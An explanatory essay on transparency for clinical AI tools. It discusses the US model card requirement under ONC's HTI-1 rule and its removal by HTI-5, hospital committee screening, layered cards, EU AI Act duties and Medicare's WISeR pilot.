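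The most informative disclosures also take the most work to produce. Wong and colleagues needed the records of 38,455 hospital stays to measure how poorly the sepsis model performed, and a patient choosing an app or a doctor using one can't repeat that analysis.

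## Who should examine a system's design

Most clinicians and patients will never test a tool themselves. Developers can describe the design to them and let them judge it, or a hospital or regulator can examine the design and users can rely on its judgement.

A doctor with a patient in the room can use a line or two about when an AI tool tends to fail. A committee deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know what it predicts, which patients' records it was trained on and how it performed at other hospitals, and may have weeks to find out.

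The two-tool example shows what screening by a committee could add. When people became more accepting of both tools, they got 2 more answers right per 100 cases with the good tool, A, and 3 fewer with the poor one, B. If design information just makes people more accepting of every tool, it helps overall only when more than three in five of the tools they use are like tool A.

Suppose vendors offer a hospital ten tools, five of each kind. If the hospital installs them all, extra acceptance results in an average of 0.5 fewer right answers per 100 cases. If a committee turns away four of the five poor ones, the same extra acceptance results in an average of about 1.2 more. The committee can help without being perfect, but only the clinician seeing the patient can decide which of tool A's 20 wrong answers to reject.

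### The American model card rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, the department says certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals and by 78% of office-based physicians. A condition of certification therefore affects nearly all American hospitals and most office-based physicians.

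In January 2024, ONC (2024) published a rule called HTI-1, which revised the certification criterion for "decision support interventions". From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. These amounted to a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's removal, groups them roughly as follows:

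- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- the plan for maintaining and monitoring it

Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. The department hoped that clinical users would themselves use the information to judge whether algorithms were fair, valid, effective and safe.

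Some in the industry objected to the rule before it was final. According to a commentary in Electronic Health Reporter, it was too broad to require source attributes for every decision support tool in a record system, and many hospitals write their own alerts, which the software vendor does not control.

### Why the agency removed it

In December 2025, ONC proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to the agency's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC released the final version on 26 October 2026. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the agency cut 14 criteria instead of 34 but still removed the source attributes, the duty to keep them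 up to date and the risk management requirements.

The final rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and some parts follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the date for the model cards, which will have been compulsory for about two years by then.

The agency gave four reasons in its proposal:

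1. Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one.
2. The expected benefits had not appeared. ONC found no published research showing that the cards had improved how health care organisations evaluate and use AI.
3. The requirement was uneven, because companies that sell similar AI outside certified record software did not have to meet it.
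4. Removing it would encourage innovation by reducing the burden on developers.

The agency gave similar reasons for its final decision. According to Nonalgorithmic, it said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

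The department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. The figure covers the whole rule, including the 14 criteria that ONC cut, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost. It also doesn't show what hospitals will spend to get the same information themselves.

### Does little use by clinicians make the cards worthless?

The agency is probably right about clinicians. The pathologists in the Google study could make little use of precision and recall until the developers turned them into advice. Doctors on a busy ward have less time than those pathologists did, so a 31-item screen is a poor way to tell them when to doubt an alert.

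But hospital committees may value a card that clinicians never open. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Those teams read a card before the tool goes live, perhaps only once. If they reject the tool because of the card, no clinician there will open the card, so counting clinicians' clicks would miss the cases in which it did the most good.

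ONC's statement covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses, so it applies to more than bedside care. But it concerned only public evidence. Hospitals seldom publish the minutes of purchasing committees, and vendors have little reason to publish how often customers open a model card. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year when ONC made the proposal, which left very little time to design, run and publish a study of its effects.

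Some committees appear to have used the cards. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online guide to clinical AI, lists source attributes as a required item when a hospital reviews a new tool. It also reports that the rule led several large academic medical centres to adopt the model card format in their own AI governance. But it doesn't show that any committee made a better decision as a result.

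In a February 2026 letter, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made the fullest argument for keeping the cards (California Department of Justice, 2026). His office had begun an inquiry in August 2022 into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools they buy. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they could see little of how vendors had built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

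These findings show that hospitals needed information. They are weaker evidence that model cards met the need, because the inquiry started more than two years before the requirement took effect. Bonta also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. People who join such a coalition are likely to say so, and they may value transparency without reading the cards. According to Bonta, 36 health systems have used the coalition's own model cards, which is more telling because adopting a card takes some effort.

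Neither side has shown how the cards affected purchasing decisions. The agency's evidence supports only a narrower conclusion than the one it drew, that the cards did little for the clinical users the department originally intended them for. Bonta argues that if providers struggle to use model cards, the agency should improve the cards. A shorter card for clinicians, with the full version kept for committees, would have addressed the complaint about time and technical background and harmed hospitals less than removing the cards.

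### What replaces the cards

ONC expects the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule to cover safety. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the anti-discrimination rule to cover them.

That rule may be harder to follow without the cards. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics as inputs. Bonta argues that the cards helped providers do this, so the agency has removed a source of information while relying on a rule that depends on it. Providers can still ask the vendor, and their duty to make reasonable efforts gives them a reason to, but a vendor that treats its model as a trade secret may refuse.

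Administrative tools can also treat patients unfairly. Bonta describes an algorithm at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that the clinic could book someone else into the same slot. It led to more double-booking for poorer and marginalised patients. No doctor would look up a booking system's model card during a consultation, and the patients probably never knew the system existed. The people who bought or ran it were the most likely to ask what data it had learned from.

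The agency had also planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. According to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. Gayed, who writes for investors and recommends a record software company in the same article, thinks the agency was right, because the government should guarantee security features that buyers can't easily verify but can let the market settle how vendors explain their AI.

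The distinction is doubtful, because a small hospital can't easily verify a model's training data either. It can try out a security feature, but using a sepsis alert won't show which hospitals' patients it was trained on. The argument about bargaining power therefore applies to model cards at least as strongly. A large university hospital may get all 31 attributes written into its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, along with new ones for every update. A rural hospital with one person in charge of software may have to accept what the vendor offers.

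In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also predicts that lighter certification will increase competition and so give providers more choice. More choice helps buyers who can compare products, but without a common format, each vendor can decide which test results to show, as Epic did with its first sepsis model. Vendors might keep a standard card voluntarily, partly because they could face more paperwork if hundreds of hospitals sent them different questionnaires.

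Vendors with poor results have the least reason to fill in voluntary cards. Compulsory cards don't entirely solve this, since the vendor still writes them. Bonta notes that in 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with a health care AI developer over false claims about its products. So a committee should check the claims in a card.

Some checks on the Dutch nodule model could be quick. The published figures imply that it should flag about 85 of every 1,000 nodules at its 17% threshold and the cancer rate of ordinary hospital patients. If a hospital installed it and saw 170 flags per 1,000, staff would know within weeks that something was different, perhaps the scanners or the patients. Follow-up would take much longer to confirm any false alarms. The hospital could notice the discrepancy only if it had the developer's figures to compare with its own.

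### Cards with different depths

A single card has to be short enough for a patient and thorough enough for a committee, which is probably impossible. A layered card would give each group of readers the part that bears on their own decision and let anyone who wanted more read further. For the nodule model, the layers might look like this:

| Reader | Decision | What the layer would contain |
|---|---|---|
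| Patient | Whether to accept the tool's involvement, and how much to worry about a flag | A doctor checks every flag; about 13 of 14 flags are false alarms; who tested the tool on this hospital's patients, and when |
| Clinician | How much weight to give this flag | The percentages run far too high in ordinary hospital patients; which kinds of nodule cause most mistakes |
| Buyer or safety committee | Whether to install the tool, and whether to keep it | The exact target, training data and source of the labels; every external validation, including poor ones; who paid; the expected rate of flags; how the vendor will report updates |

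The patient's layer leaves out the method, because its description could be the same for a bad tool as for a good one. It also depends on the committee's layer. A hospital can't truthfully tell patients who tested the tool on its own patients if nobody did, so writing the patient's layer could reveal a gap in the committee's. The clinician's layer is the hardest to write, because the developer has to find out where the tool fails and describe those cases in terms a doctor can recognise.

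Respondents to the Coalition for Health AI's survey particularly supported publishing models' limits and risks, testing for bias in real use and checking fairness across groups of patients. All of that would fit in the committee's layer. But none of the experiments on patients or clinicians tested a layered card. A reassuring top layer might raise trust in people who never read the rest, as the "How this works" link did.

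### Information for hospitals in European law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives most of the information to organisations. It requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to supply instructions to the "deployer", the organisation or professional that uses the system. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups and what data its developers used. This information is similar to that on the American cards, but it is addressed to the hospital as much as to the doctor.

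The 2024 text also requires makers and deployers to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. The Lahore trials give some reason to doubt how much this duty achieves, since doctors followed flawed advice even after 20 hours of training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems and replacing the literacy duty with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage such training. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so the 2024 text is no longer a reliable guide to the deadlines or to what hospitals must teach their staff.

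### Does this only move the trust problem?

If patients and clinicians rely on a hospital committee or a regulator to examine a tool's design, they have to trust that body instead of the tool. This is a serious objection because, as De Proost and Pozzi argue, some patients have good reason to doubt the institution itself. Institutions can also judge badly, as the spread of Epic's first sepsis model suggests.

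Approval is useful only if the institution can tell good tools from poor ones. If half of the tools on offer are good, a committee that approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones produces a list that is 75% good (45 of every 60 approved). If a committee approves 90% of both kinds, half of its list is still poor, and a doctor learns nothing from its approval. Yet patients are likely to find both approvals reassuring, since in the experiments on labels an official endorsement raised trust without any evidence of how strict it was.

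People who rely on a committee to examine medical AI still have to judge the committee, but that is easier, at least in part, than judging the AI. Judging a nodule model requires thousands of scans and an understanding of sensitivity and specificity. Anyone can ask whether a committee tests tools on local patients, who sits on it, whether its members gain from the purchase, how many tools it has refused and whether it has ever withdrawn one. A hospital could publish the answers on a single page. A committee that had never refused a tool would deserve suspicion, although a high number of refusals would not prove that it refused the right ones.

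Many hospitals are not ready for this work. When the US health department asked the sector for its views on AI, respondents wanted support with governance and help evaluating tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Four months later, the department finalised the removal of the one federal document that hospitals could have used as a starting point. According to Nonalgorithmic, from the end of December no federal rule will require developers to monitor how a predictive tool performs after a hospital installs it, so there may be no monitoring unless the hospital does it.

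Regulators can examine tools on everyone's behalf, but they don't always publish what they find. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, will pay for certain treatments. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and an online portal that was not ready. The agency did not announce the demands, and the public learned of them because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records.

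The same records show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that clinician review raised the total to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This may not be an error rate, because if the companies built the AI to approve clear cases and pass on the rest, many of those requests were handled as intended. WISeR also covers payment decisions, not diagnosis. But the program shows that a regulator can have the information that patients and doctors would want about a tool while they rely on the tool without it.

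Outsiders exposed these problems, as they had with the sepsis model and the skin cancer apps. People who distrust their hospital have the most to gain from outside scrutiny because it doesn't depend on the hospital's goodwill. But outsiders need access to the design, and HTI-1 gave the source attributes only to users of the software. Outside researchers had no right to see them, even while the rule was in force. A public register of the committee's layer would let outsiders check the tool and the institution that approved it, even if hardly any patients ever looked at it.
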